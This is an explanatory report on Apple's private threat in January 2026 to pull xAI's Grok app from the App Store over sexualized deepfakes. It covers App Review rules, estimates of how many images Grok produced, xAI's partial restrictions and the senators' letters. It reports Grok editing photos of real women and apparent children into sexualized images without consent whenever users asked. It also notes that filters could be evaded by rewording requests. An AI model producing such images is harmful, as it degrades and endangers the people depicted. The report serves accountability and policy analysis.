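# Apple's private threat to remove Grok from the App Store over sexual deepfakes

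## Grok, X and Apple's rules for apps

In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that it would remove the Grok app from the App Store unless xAI stopped Grok from making sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-edited images that show real people in a sexualized way. Grok is xAI's chatbot and image generator. Users of the social network X had been using it to sexualize photographs of women and children without their consent. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualized images within days, according to the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026). Apple made no public comment at the time. Its warning became public in April 2026, when NBC News reported on a letter from Apple to three US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján. The senators had urged Apple and Google in January to remove both the X and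 Grok apps, as the Office of Senator Ron Wyden announced in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. According to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), Apple found that both apps broke its rules, demanded a plan for moderating content, rejected xAI's first fix and approved a later one. Grok stayed in the store throughout. Every statement about the letter here is based on passages that other outlets quoted from NBC's report.

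### Who owns Grok, and where it makes images

Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year after he bought Twitter, which he renamed X. In March 2025 xAI took over X, so by January 2026 one company ran both the image generator and the social network where its pictures were spreading. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, which is why some later documents name SpaceX or SpaceXAI instead.

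People could ask Grok for an image in four places. On X, anyone could tag the Grok account under a public post and ask it to alter the photo there. This account, the Grok reply bot, posted the edited picture in the same thread, where anyone could see it, including the person in the photo. The X app also had a Grok tab, which opened a private chat. xAI offered Grok as a separate app and a website as well.

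Apple's rules cover the Grok app and the X app, including the Grok reply bot and tab inside X. They don't cover Grok's website or X in a browser. In the introduction to these rules, the *App Review Guidelines* (2025), Apple directs developers whose ideas don't suit the App Store to the open internet and its own Safari browser. So an iPhone owner could have kept using Grok in Safari even if Apple had removed both apps.

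### How App Review works

Outside the European Union and Japan, where Apple also allows rival app marketplaces, iPhone users normally get apps from the App Store. Apple checks each app and update before it appears in the store, a process called App Review.

The developer uploads a finished version of the app, called a build, to App Store Connect, the site where developers manage their apps, along with a description, screenshots and notes for the reviewer. The notes have to describe new features specifically. If the app needs a login, Apple wants a working demo account. It also wants the developer's servers switched on so that the reviewer can use the app as a customer would. The submission waits in a queue until a reviewer takes it up, and Apple then either clears it for distribution or rejects it. Apple's *App and submission statuses* sets out the stages. In *App Review*, a guide for developers,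 Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in under 24 hours on average.

Apple tells a developer whose submission fails which guideline the app violates. Apple's *Reply to App Review messages* describes how the two sides can then correspond, with screenshots and documents attached, until the developer resubmits. A developer who thinks Apple has misjudged the app can appeal to the App Review Board. For apps already in the store, Apple will let a bug fix through despite a guideline violation and leave the violation for the next submission, unless the violation raises legal or safety concerns. xAI could hardly have counted on this exception, because Apple's rules on sexual content are in a chapter headed "Safety".

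When Apple rejects an update, the version already in the App Store stays available, because Apple tracks an app's availability separately from the status of its latest submission. The developer cannot release anything new until Apple approves it. iPhones install approved updates automatically unless the owner changes the setting.

Removing an app from the App Store stops new users from downloading it but doesn't delete it from phones. Apple tells developers in *App Store Improvements* that a removed app stays fully functional for current users, who can still make in-app purchases. Apple wrote this about its routine removal of outdated and non-compliant apps, and it might handle a safety case more severely. Under those terms, though, people who already had Grok on their phones would have kept a working image generator. Apple's power over xAI was mostly commercial, since it could cut off new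 iPhone customers but couldn't shut down the model.

In its letter, Apple treats rejecting a submission and removing an app as separate sanctions. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes a passage in which Apple says it rejected a Grok submission and told the developer to make further changes, "or the app could be removed from the App Store". During that exchange, iPhone owners could still download the version of Grok that Apple had approved earlier.

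Apple rejects submissions far more often than it removes apps. In its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple says it reviewed 9.1 million submissions during the year and rejected 2.09 million, or 23%. Nearly 800,000 of the rejected submissions were app updates, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The Safety chapter accounted for 151,159 rejections. Apple removed 166,899 apps, most of them for fraud (90,608) or in its clean-up of outdated apps (72,271). It removed 360 apps for sexual content and 241 under its rule on user-generated content.

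Appeals against removal also rarely succeed. Developers filed 26,305 of them in 2025 and Apple restored 423 apps, though most of the appeals concerned apps that it had removed for illegality or fraud. In the same year, Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. For a developer in xAI's position, changing the app and resubmitting it was the usual way to resolve the problem.

### The rules in January 2026

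Three guidelines matter most here, and their wording in January 2026 was that of the version Apple had dated 13 November 2025.

Guideline 1.1 is the broadest. It bars content that is offensive, upsetting, in exceptionally poor taste "or just plain creepy". One of its examples, 1.1.1, is mean-spirited content, particularly where the app is likely to humiliate or harm a targeted individual. That fairly describes a fake nude of a classmate, although Apple seems to have written it with insults and prejudice in mind.

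Guideline 1.1.4 bars overtly sexual or pornographic material, which Apple defines as text or pictures that explicitly show genitals or sex acts and are meant to arouse rather than stir "aesthetic or emotional feelings". A nude deepfake easily fits this definition, but an edit that puts a real woman in a bikini arguably doesn't, since it shows neither. For pictures like that, Apple would have had to rely on the general wording of 1.1 or on the line about humiliation.

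None of the three guidelines mentioned consent. Apple banned pornography whether or not the person pictured had agreed to it, and it didn't add nonconsensual intimate imagery to its rules by name until October 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *Apple updates App Store rules*. The omission made little difference for nudes but mattered a lot for milder images. A bikini edit is wrong because the woman never agreed to it, and a reviewer looking for explicit content would find no problem with it.

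Guideline 1.2 requires any app with user-generated content or social networking to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report offensive content and get a timely response, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. X plainly falls under this rule. It is less clear whether the Grok app does, because the user supplies a request and perhaps a photo, but the model makes the picture, and the January wording did not settle whether the result counts as "user-generated". The answer may not have mattered much in practice, because guideline 4.7 also requires filtering, reporting and blocking. That guideline covers software that is not built into the app itself, including chatbots, and makes the developer responsible for it.

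Guideline 1.2 sets no standard for how well a filter must work, so a developer could claim to comply with one that catches very little. Apple has to judge whether a filter is adequate, as it did when it complained that xAI's first changes "didn't go far enough", a phrase that MacRumors quotes from the letter.

Under the harshest sentence in 1.2, which follows that list, apps that "end up being used primarily" for certain purposes do not belong in the store, and Apple may remove them "without notice". The purposes include pornographic content, bullying and the "objectification of real people", for which Apple's example is "hot-or-not" voting, where users rate strangers' looks. Using an app to undress a stranger in a photo surely objectifies a real person, but it is harder to show that the app is used "primarily" for such purposes.

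On the plainer reading of Apple's rule, "primarily" covered neither X nor Grok. People use X for news, politics, sport and arguments, and even millions of sexualized images would be a small part of what they post. The Grok app is a general chatbot that people also use for questions, writing and code. Apple has published no breakdown of what iPhone owners did with Grok in January, and the answer would change if most of them were using it to undress people in images. The rule is also about whether an *app* belongs in the store, and its examples suggest products with one dubious purpose. Because the rule covers "user-generated content or services" and depends on how people end up using an app, whatever the developer intended, one could try to apply it more strictly, to the image editor alone and only for the days of the surge. Apple would have had a much better case on that reading.

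That did not protect either app from removal. The "primarily" sentence only allows Apple to skip the warning, and a breach of 1.1 or a failed filter is a violation whatever share of use it involves. The introduction to the guidelines gives Apple more discretion, because Apple reserves the right to reject anything it believes is "over the line" and borrows a Supreme Court justice's remark about knowing it when he saw it. Apple did not have to measure how much of their use broke the rules to find against both apps, and it gave notice in private. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the conclusion that X and Grok were "in violation of its guidelines".

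By April 2026, Apple had added "random or anonymous chat" to the list of unwelcome uses in 1.2 of its *App Review Guidelines*, leaving 1.1 and 1.1.4 unchanged. A June 2026 addition to 1.2 is closer to the Grok case. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reported that developers were now responsible for removing content that breaks the rules. If Apple finds such content, it will ask the developer to remove it and provide a plan for doing better. Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app until the developer can show improvement, and it can remove an app immediately for egregious or repeated behavior. Apple had followed nearly the same procedure with xAI in January, before the guideline included these steps. MacRumors named Grok as an app that Apple had threatened under 1.2.

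### What a check at submission can establish

All these rules depend on Apple being able to find out what an app does by looking at it. Apple can only partly do that with Grok, because the image model does not run on the phone.

The Grok app sends a user's request and any attached photo to xAI's servers, where a model makes the picture that the app then displays. Whether Grok will undress the person in the photo depends on how xAI trained the model, on filters that check the request or the finished image, and on settings that decide who may use which feature. xAI can change any of these on its servers at any time, without submitting a new build of the app to Apple's App Review.

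X's statement after NBC's report, which MacRumors reproduces, lists prompt filters, "frequent model updates" and real-time analysis of users' attempts at evasion among its safeguards. These can all change between app versions, so xAI could repair Grok within hours without waiting for Apple. It could also loosen Grok's safeguards just as fast, without changing the app's version number.

A reviewer who opens the app tests the service as it runs that day, using whatever requests he or she thinks to try. Those requests can miss failures, because an image model may refuse one wording and accept another. Apple handles about 25,000 submissions a day, most within 24 hours, which leaves reviewers little time to repeatedly try to trick a chatbot, although Apple spends longer reviewing complex apps.

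Apple's guidelines in January 2026 had rules about changing an app after approval, but they fit this case badly. Guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features, but an image sent from a server isn't code. Guideline 2.3.1 forbids hidden features and requires developers to describe product changes in their notes to the reviewer, but those notes accompany a submission, and developers can loosen a filter on a server without submitting anything.

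Michael Tsai, who writes a blog about Apple software, argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026) that App Review "is not actually capable of defending against bait-and-switch", in which a developer passes review with a harmless app and then changes it. He was responding to a WIRED investigation of apps that posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Each app contacted a server when someone downloaded it, and the server's response determined whether that person saw the harmless version or a generator of explicit images.

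Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for changing after review, so it does catch such changes. But it caught them only after approving the apps, and it describes them as cases of intended financial fraud. The count also doesn't include any apps Apple missed. Tsai is right about the check at submission, but less clearly right about everything Apple does afterwards.

xAI advertised Grok's image generator openly, and Apple knew about it when it approved the app, so Grok was not a bait-and-switch app. Reviewers could not establish in advance how the model would respond to millions of people, some of them determined to get around its limits. Apple's demand for a moderation plan therefore makes more sense than another review alone would have, since a plan covers the weeks between submissions. But Apple would have to keep testing the live service, as any journalist with an account could, to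 find out whether xAI was following the plan.

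## The surge of sexualized images and xAI's first restrictions

On 24 December 2025, Musk announced a new X feature that let people edit photos others had posted, without the poster's permission or knowledge. At the end of the month, large numbers of X users began replying to other people's photos with short requests to the Grok reply bot, such as "put her in a bikini". Isolated cases had surfaced in May, but Harrison Dupré (2026) dates the start of the trend to 28–31 December in *Live Coverage*, a running timeline for the website Futurism.

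Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a sexual deepfake used to take more work. Someone had to find a capable tool, typically a nudify app or website, get a photo and upload it, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere else. On X, the photo and the tool were already in the same place, and Grok posted its answer publicly, so a single reply did all of this.

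*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person prompting Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, so they don't measure how many people edited strangers' photos. But at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, and the most common words in those requests included "her", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing".

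Most of the minors Bouchaud found were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then added their own requests. Under one post, they asked for a tiny bikini and explicitly sexual edits, and Grok complied every time.

### Why Grok was so permissive

Users didn't have to trick Grok into any of this. Plain requests were enough, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

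xAI had chosen to allow more than its rivals did. In August 2025 it introduced a "spicy mode" that could generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. Musk pitched Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards, as Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press. xAI even used spicy mode as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

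Spicy mode is only part of the explanation. Grok typically refused to make nudes but would put people from photographs into revealing clothes, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. AI Forensics found that images from Grok's website and app were far more explicit than those the reply bot posted on X. So xAI's tolerance of adult content probably mattered most on the website and in the app. On X, the bigger problem was that Grok treated bikini images as harmless, whether or not the person shown had agreed to them. Apple's guideline 1.1.4 also didn't address consent.

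Other companies' image generators can also make sexual deepfakes, and so can Photoshop with more effort. But Grok was free to use on X, within daily limits, and it posted the images where other users could see them.

### How many images Grok made

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The reply bot posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Musk's post surely advertised the feature, but it's hard to say how much of the increase he caused, since the feature was only days old and the trend was already growing.

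The best-known estimate of how many of these pictures were sexualized comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse and disinformation. CCDH used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 to be sexualized, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaling these figures up to all 4.6 million images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

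Over the eleven days, Grok posted an average of about 190 sexualized images a minute, and one that appeared to show a child about every 41 seconds. The peak rate must have been higher, because the first two days came before the big jump in volume.

The same counts can be used to calculate the sampling error. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.65 and *n* at 20,000, this is about 0.7 of a percentage point, or some 30,000 images either way, so sampling error adds very little uncertainty to the total of 3 million. The figure for children is much less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

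This margin doesn't cover mistakes by the AI tool, which had to guess people's ages from their looks. Nor does it measure whether CCDH chose the right definition of a sexualized image. CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This definition is broad, and presumably covers Musk's own bikini picture.

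Other researchers defined sexualized images differently and got different shares. The New York Times ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Its deliberately conservative estimate, which counted only women, was 41%, or 1.8 million images. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to examine 20,000 images from the last week of December and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them.

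Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, found the highest share. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that she followed the reply bot for 24 hours in early January and classed 85% of its images as sexually suggestive or nudifying, about 6,700 an hour. Those numbers imply a total of fewer than 8,000 images an hour, while the Times count works out at more than 20,000, so Oh may have seen only some of the bot's images. Even the lowest of these estimates puts the total well over a million.

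Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH because of this dispute can use the Times figure, which comes from a separate analysis.

### What the three million figure leaves out

CCDH counted 23,338 sexualized images of children made by Grok, but the number of victims is unknown because one child can appear in many images, as the teenager in Bouchaud's example did. The number of people who requested the images is also unknown, although the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users.

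CCDH's total of three million images includes more than sexual deepfakes. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it counted edited photos of real people together with images of people Grok invented from a text description. The total also includes images from users who asked Grok to edit their own pictures. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) noted that CCDH's report did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the person shown.

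Later writers often dropped this distinction. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, wrote of "an estimated 3 million sexual deepfakes", and Fontana and colleagues describe the CCDH estimate as covering images of real people. A large share of the three million very likely did show real people who had not consented, given how users were prompting Grok under other people's posts, but no one has measured that share.

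In another way, the estimate is too low, because CCDH and the Times counted only what the reply bot posted publicly on X. They could not see what people made privately in the Grok app, on Grok's website or in the Grok tab in X. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who looked underage. It didn't describe those conversations as a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of private use was sexual. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, said people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

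On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His denial didn't address most of the complaints. The CCDH figure doesn't directly contradict it, since a picture of a child in a bikini counts as sexualized without being a nude.

X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

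### What xAI restricted, and where

xAI and X announced two rounds of restrictions in January. Neither covered every place where people could use Grok.

| Announced | Grok reply bot | Grok tab and "Edit image" button in X | Grok app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Images for paying subscribers only | Still free | Still free |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user; no generating such images where they are illegal | In the Grok tab, no generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | No new restriction |

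Conger and colleagues date xAI's first restriction to 8 January, probably because of the time difference. From then on, the reply bot told most people who asked for an image that they needed a subscription. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* pointed out that subscribers paying $8 a month could still tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask it to undress her. The separate app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

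X argued that it could hold paying users to account if they broke the law. A payment card is harder to fake than a username, but Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender afterwards does not stop the image from being made. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts making sexualized pictures of her were already paying for verification. The British government said X had merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service".

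AI Forensics found that verified accounts requested 22% of the reply bot's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. The paywall shut out the users behind more than three quarters of the images, and the number of images fell sharply, but X had not changed what Grok would do for users who still had access.

AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of the reply bot's images by 13–14 January, down from about half at the end of December. A paywall explains why there were fewer images, but it doesn't easily explain why the sexualized share fell so much. xAI had probably tightened Grok's filters around the time X announced its second round of restrictions, or shortly before. Apple was also pressing xAI privately that month, so the public record can't show whose pressure led to which change.

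X's statement of 14 January announced two restrictions. The first stopped the reply bot from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to all users, including subscribers, and the version of the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes includes the word "globally". The second was a geoblock that stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear "and similar attire" through the reply bot or "in Grok in X". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement as applying this block only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The announcement therefore didn't change the private Grok tab in countries without such a law.

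Reporters started testing the new limits the next morning. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that the Associated Press found free users could still edit images with X's "Edit image" button, in the Grok app and on the website, and that a free account in California could still generate people in bikinis. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reports that Grok's website produced a picture of Musk in a bikini on request and would then remove the bikini. Harrison Dupré lists reports from WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge that the app and website were still making photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain.

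Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the reply bot had begun ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI had first addressed the bot's replies, the most visible part of the problem, and had made few changes to its own app, one of the two that Apple distributed.

### The first official responses

Governments reacted within days. On 2 January India gave X 72 hours to take down unlawful content and report what it had done, and French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes. Ofcom, which regulates online safety in Britain, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. By 9 January the three US senators had also appealed to Apple and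 Google. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later.

Some of these authorities had power over X but not over all of Grok. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It applied to X, but AI Forensics noted that it did not yet cover Grok's own website and apps. So xAI could ease the pressure in Europe by restricting the reply bot on X, while users continued to undress people in images with the same model on Grok's website and apps.

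California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. A state can follow such a letter with a lawsuit, but the letter is not a court order. Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit fakes of minors or of people who had not consented, and that it stop helping others to do so. He also demanded that it end any role in making or distributing images of apparent minors in sexual conduct. He gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

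Bonta cited California's criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and on distributing intimate images without consent, its ban on unfair business practices, and a statute that lets people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. His demands named no particular product, so they covered the Grok app and website as well as the reply bot. X's announcement two days earlier had not covered the app or website.

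Bonta's request covered fewer kinds of images than X had already promised to stop making. The civil statute defines sexually explicit material as nudity or sexual conduct, so it would probably not cover a fake of an adult woman in an ordinary bikini. X had just told users that the reply bot would no longer make such edits for anyone.

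## Public demands that Apple and Google remove the apps

On 9 January 2026, as X began limiting the reply bot's images to paying subscribers, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. Ron Wyden of Oregon, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the request in a letter to the companies' chief executives, Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai. They wanted the apps removed "until X's policy violations are addressed", as quoted in Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). They asked for a reply by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google* (2026).

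### The senators' case

The senators based their argument on the stores' own rules. CyberScoop reported in *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app* that they cited Apple's freedom to act against content that is offensive or "just plain creepy". Google's rules are more specific and require apps to prohibit users from creating or sharing content that facilitates child abuse. Google can immediately remove an app that breaks this rule.

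When Reuters asked about the letter, X pointed to a 2 January post saying that it acts against illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. X could claim that this policy formally meets Google's rule, but a ban on what users may post is a weak defense when the company's own bot makes and publishes the images.

The senators also wrote that "there can be no mistake about X's knowledge" of what was happening, and they called its response negligent at best. As evidence, Senator Ron Wyden's office mentioned that Musk had reacted to the trend with laugh-cry emojis, but this proves little because CyberScoop found that he was laughing at a fake of himself in a bikini. Better evidence is that X had posted about illegal content a week before the letter and had just put the feature behind a paywall because of the outcry.

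Wyden's office also cited researchers who had found more than 70 sexualized images of children that the Grok app had reportedly made since August. Later estimates for the reply bot were much higher, but this finding mattered for Apple and Google because it concerned the separate app and went back months before the surge.

The senators' last argument was that leaving the apps up would "undermine your claims in public and in court" that Apple's and Google's stores are safer than downloading apps directly. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, quoted their next sentence, which said the companies had used this safety claim to oppose new competition laws and to defend their payment systems against lawsuits. Gruber (2026) thought this was a good pressure point, writing that the companies can't enforce their rules both rigorously and selectively.

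Apple had made this argument in court. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge attended the trial in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged Apple's control of iPhone apps. Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards* quotes her recollection that Apple objected to Epic's store because it let people install Itch.io, an independent games shop, and that Apple called some of the shop's games "offensive and sexualized". An opposing lawyer could easily compare that complaint with Grok's output.

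Apple asks judges and legislators to accept its control over iPhone apps, arguing that it uses that control to protect people, but in this very visible case it seemed not to. One failure doesn't prove that Apple's store is no safer than direct downloads, since a store can miss some terrible apps and still keep out many others. The criticism of Apple has less force against Google, because Android users can already install apps from outside Google's store.

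### The comparison with the immigration apps

The senators contrasted the companies' silence about Grok with their treatment of apps for reporting sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. The senators wrote that those apps weren't creating or hosting anything harmful or illegal, yet the companies removed them "based entirely on the Administration's claims" that the apps put officers at risk.

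ICEBlock was the best known of these apps. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, launched it in April 2025 and said it had more than a million users. Users reported sightings of ICE officers, and the app alerted other iPhone users within five miles. Red Dot worked similarly. Eyes Up archived videos of ICE operations, and its developer told 404 Media that it did no real-time tracking.

| App | Apple | Google |
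|---|---|---|
| ICEBlock | Removed it on 2 October 2025 | Never carried it |
| Red Dot | Removed it around the same time | Removed it around the same time |
| Eyes Up | Removed it on 3 October 2025 | Still carried it in November 2026 |

Apple removed ICEBlock the same day the government formally asked it to. Aaron's *Amended Complaint* (2026), in his lawsuit against the government, quotes Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, announcing on 2 October that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple told Aaron that day that it had removed the app. Wyden's office blamed pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, but this demand came from the Justice Department.

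Apple had resisted removing ICEBlock for longer than this suggests. *ICEBlock creator devastated by Google, Apple decision to remove app after pressure* (Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan, 2025) reported that Bondi had warned on television in July that Aaron "better watch out". Apple kept the app in the store for months after that. In September, a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps that track ICE agents, though not that he had used one. Apple acted within hours only when Bondi, the country's chief law enforcement official, demanded the app's removal. When the senators wrote their letter, the surge of Grok images was less than two weeks old, so Apple had not yet been slower over Grok than over ICEBlock.

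In July 2026, Apple confirmed to Representative Jamie Raskin that it had removed ICEBlock over concerns about agents' safety, including some raised by the Trump administration (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Raskin wrote back in September to challenge that explanation.

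Apple could point to a real difference between ICEBlock and Grok. It told Aaron that his app broke the rules because "its purpose is to provide location information about law enforcement officers". A developer can't fix that kind of violation without abandoning the app. xAI could stop Grok from undressing people and still have a chatbot, so it made more sense to give xAI a chance to correct the problem. This doesn't make the decision on ICEBlock right. Aaron pointed out that Apple's own Maps app lets drivers report speed traps, and that people can find ICE agents at a detention facility without an app.

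Apple's removal of Eyes Up is harder to explain because the app didn't show where officers were, so the reason Apple gave for removing ICEBlock didn't apply. Apple told the developer, Mark Hodges, that he had broken the guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and refused his appeal, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). That is guideline 1.1.1, which also covers apps likely to humiliate a targeted individual. If Apple could apply this rule to an archive of videos showing public officials at work, it could surely apply it to an app that made images of women in bikinis without their consent. Of the three apps, Eyes Up best supports the senators' comparison, although the quoted parts of their letter name only ICEBlock and Red Dot.

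Removal also did more damage to ICEBlock than it would have done to Grok. ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version, so Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, expected the removal to eventually kill the service. Grok had its own website and was also available within X. Apple removed ICEBlock over a risk that officials had not shown to be real, while the harm from Grok was plain to see on X.

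The comparison is weaker for Google. Google had never carried ICEBlock, and it said the Justice Department had not approached it before it removed similar apps, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps after pressure* (2025). Google told 404 Media that the apps it removed shared the location of a "vulnerable group" that had recently suffered a violent attack connected to such apps. That reason is open to doubt, since the group was armed federal officers. But Google did not remove Eyes Up, which suggests that it distinguished between live locations and recorded video.

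The senators' request that Apple remove two apps is in some tension with their own objection that Apple had removed lawful apps because politicians wanted them gone. Such requests have worked before. Tsai recalls that Democratic senators asked Apple in 2011 to remove apps that warned drivers about drunk-driving checkpoints. Apple first defended the apps as good for public safety, then banned them after senators questioned one of its executives at a hearing.

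American lawyers call this kind of pressure "jawboning", and the Supreme Court ruled on two such cases in 2024, as Calvert (2026) explains in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech. In April 2026 a federal judge found that the government had probably broken this rule over Eyes Up and described officials' posts as "thinly veiled threats", according to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*. The government settled the case in November and agreed to a permanent injunction. Aaron's suit over ICEBlock was still pending.

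Three senators from the minority party embarrassed Apple in an open letter, but they could not prosecute it or order a regulator to investigate it. Some of the images they asked Apple to act against were plainly illegal, whereas the apps for reporting ICE sightings mostly carried information about what officers were doing in public. The senators' position is consistent if the objection is to threats and the suppression of lawful speech, but not if it is simply that Apple listens to politicians.

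### The advocacy groups' letter

On 14 January, 28 advocacy groups also demanded that Apple and Google remove the apps, in separate open letters to the two companies. UltraViolet, a women's rights group, organized the letters. The other signatories included the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the children's group Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America. The letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, appears in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

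The groups relied on Genevieve Oh's finding that the reply bot posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. They also cited the same research as showing that five other leading websites for such material averaged a combined 79 new "declothing" images an hour, so Grok's rate was about 85 times as high. The two counts may not cover the same thing, because "sexually suggestive" images include more than those that undress somebody. Even if only a tenth of Grok's images were comparable, the reply bot would have made more than eight times as many as all five sites together.

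The letter also cites a much lower figure from Copyleaks, a company that analyzes online content, which found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. Oh's rate is about 112 a minute. The groups presented both numbers as signs of enormous scale and didn't explain the gap. Different definitions may explain part of it, since Copyleaks counted only images it judged nonconsensual, but the gap is so large that Copyleaks probably also saw only a small part of what Grok posted.

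The groups also quoted weaker evidence, an apology that Grok had generated for making a sexualized picture of two girls on 28 December. They called it an admission, putting the word in quotation marks. A chatbot will write an apology if someone asks for one, so the text is not a statement by xAI and can't establish what the company knew or whether it was reviewing anything. The picture would be much better evidence.

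The groups made a useful argument from Apple's rule that an app must obey the law everywhere its developer offers it. They also cited guideline 1.2, but it is difficult to show that people used X or Grok "primarily" to objectify others, as that guideline requires. The legal requirement avoids this problem, because an app that produces illegal images of children breaks the law whatever else people do with it. It doesn't cover every bikini edit, since the law on those varies from place to place, but it covers the worst material.

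They also accused Apple of profiting from the abuse. X's paywall gave some support to this accusation, because Apple normally takes a commission on in-app subscriptions. The groups said X had at least one million paying subscribers, and CyberScoop cites an estimate of 1.3 to 3.7 million, derived from in-app purchases. Nobody has shown how many people subscribed to keep using Grok's image editor, so Apple's earnings from those subscriptions are unknown and may have been small.

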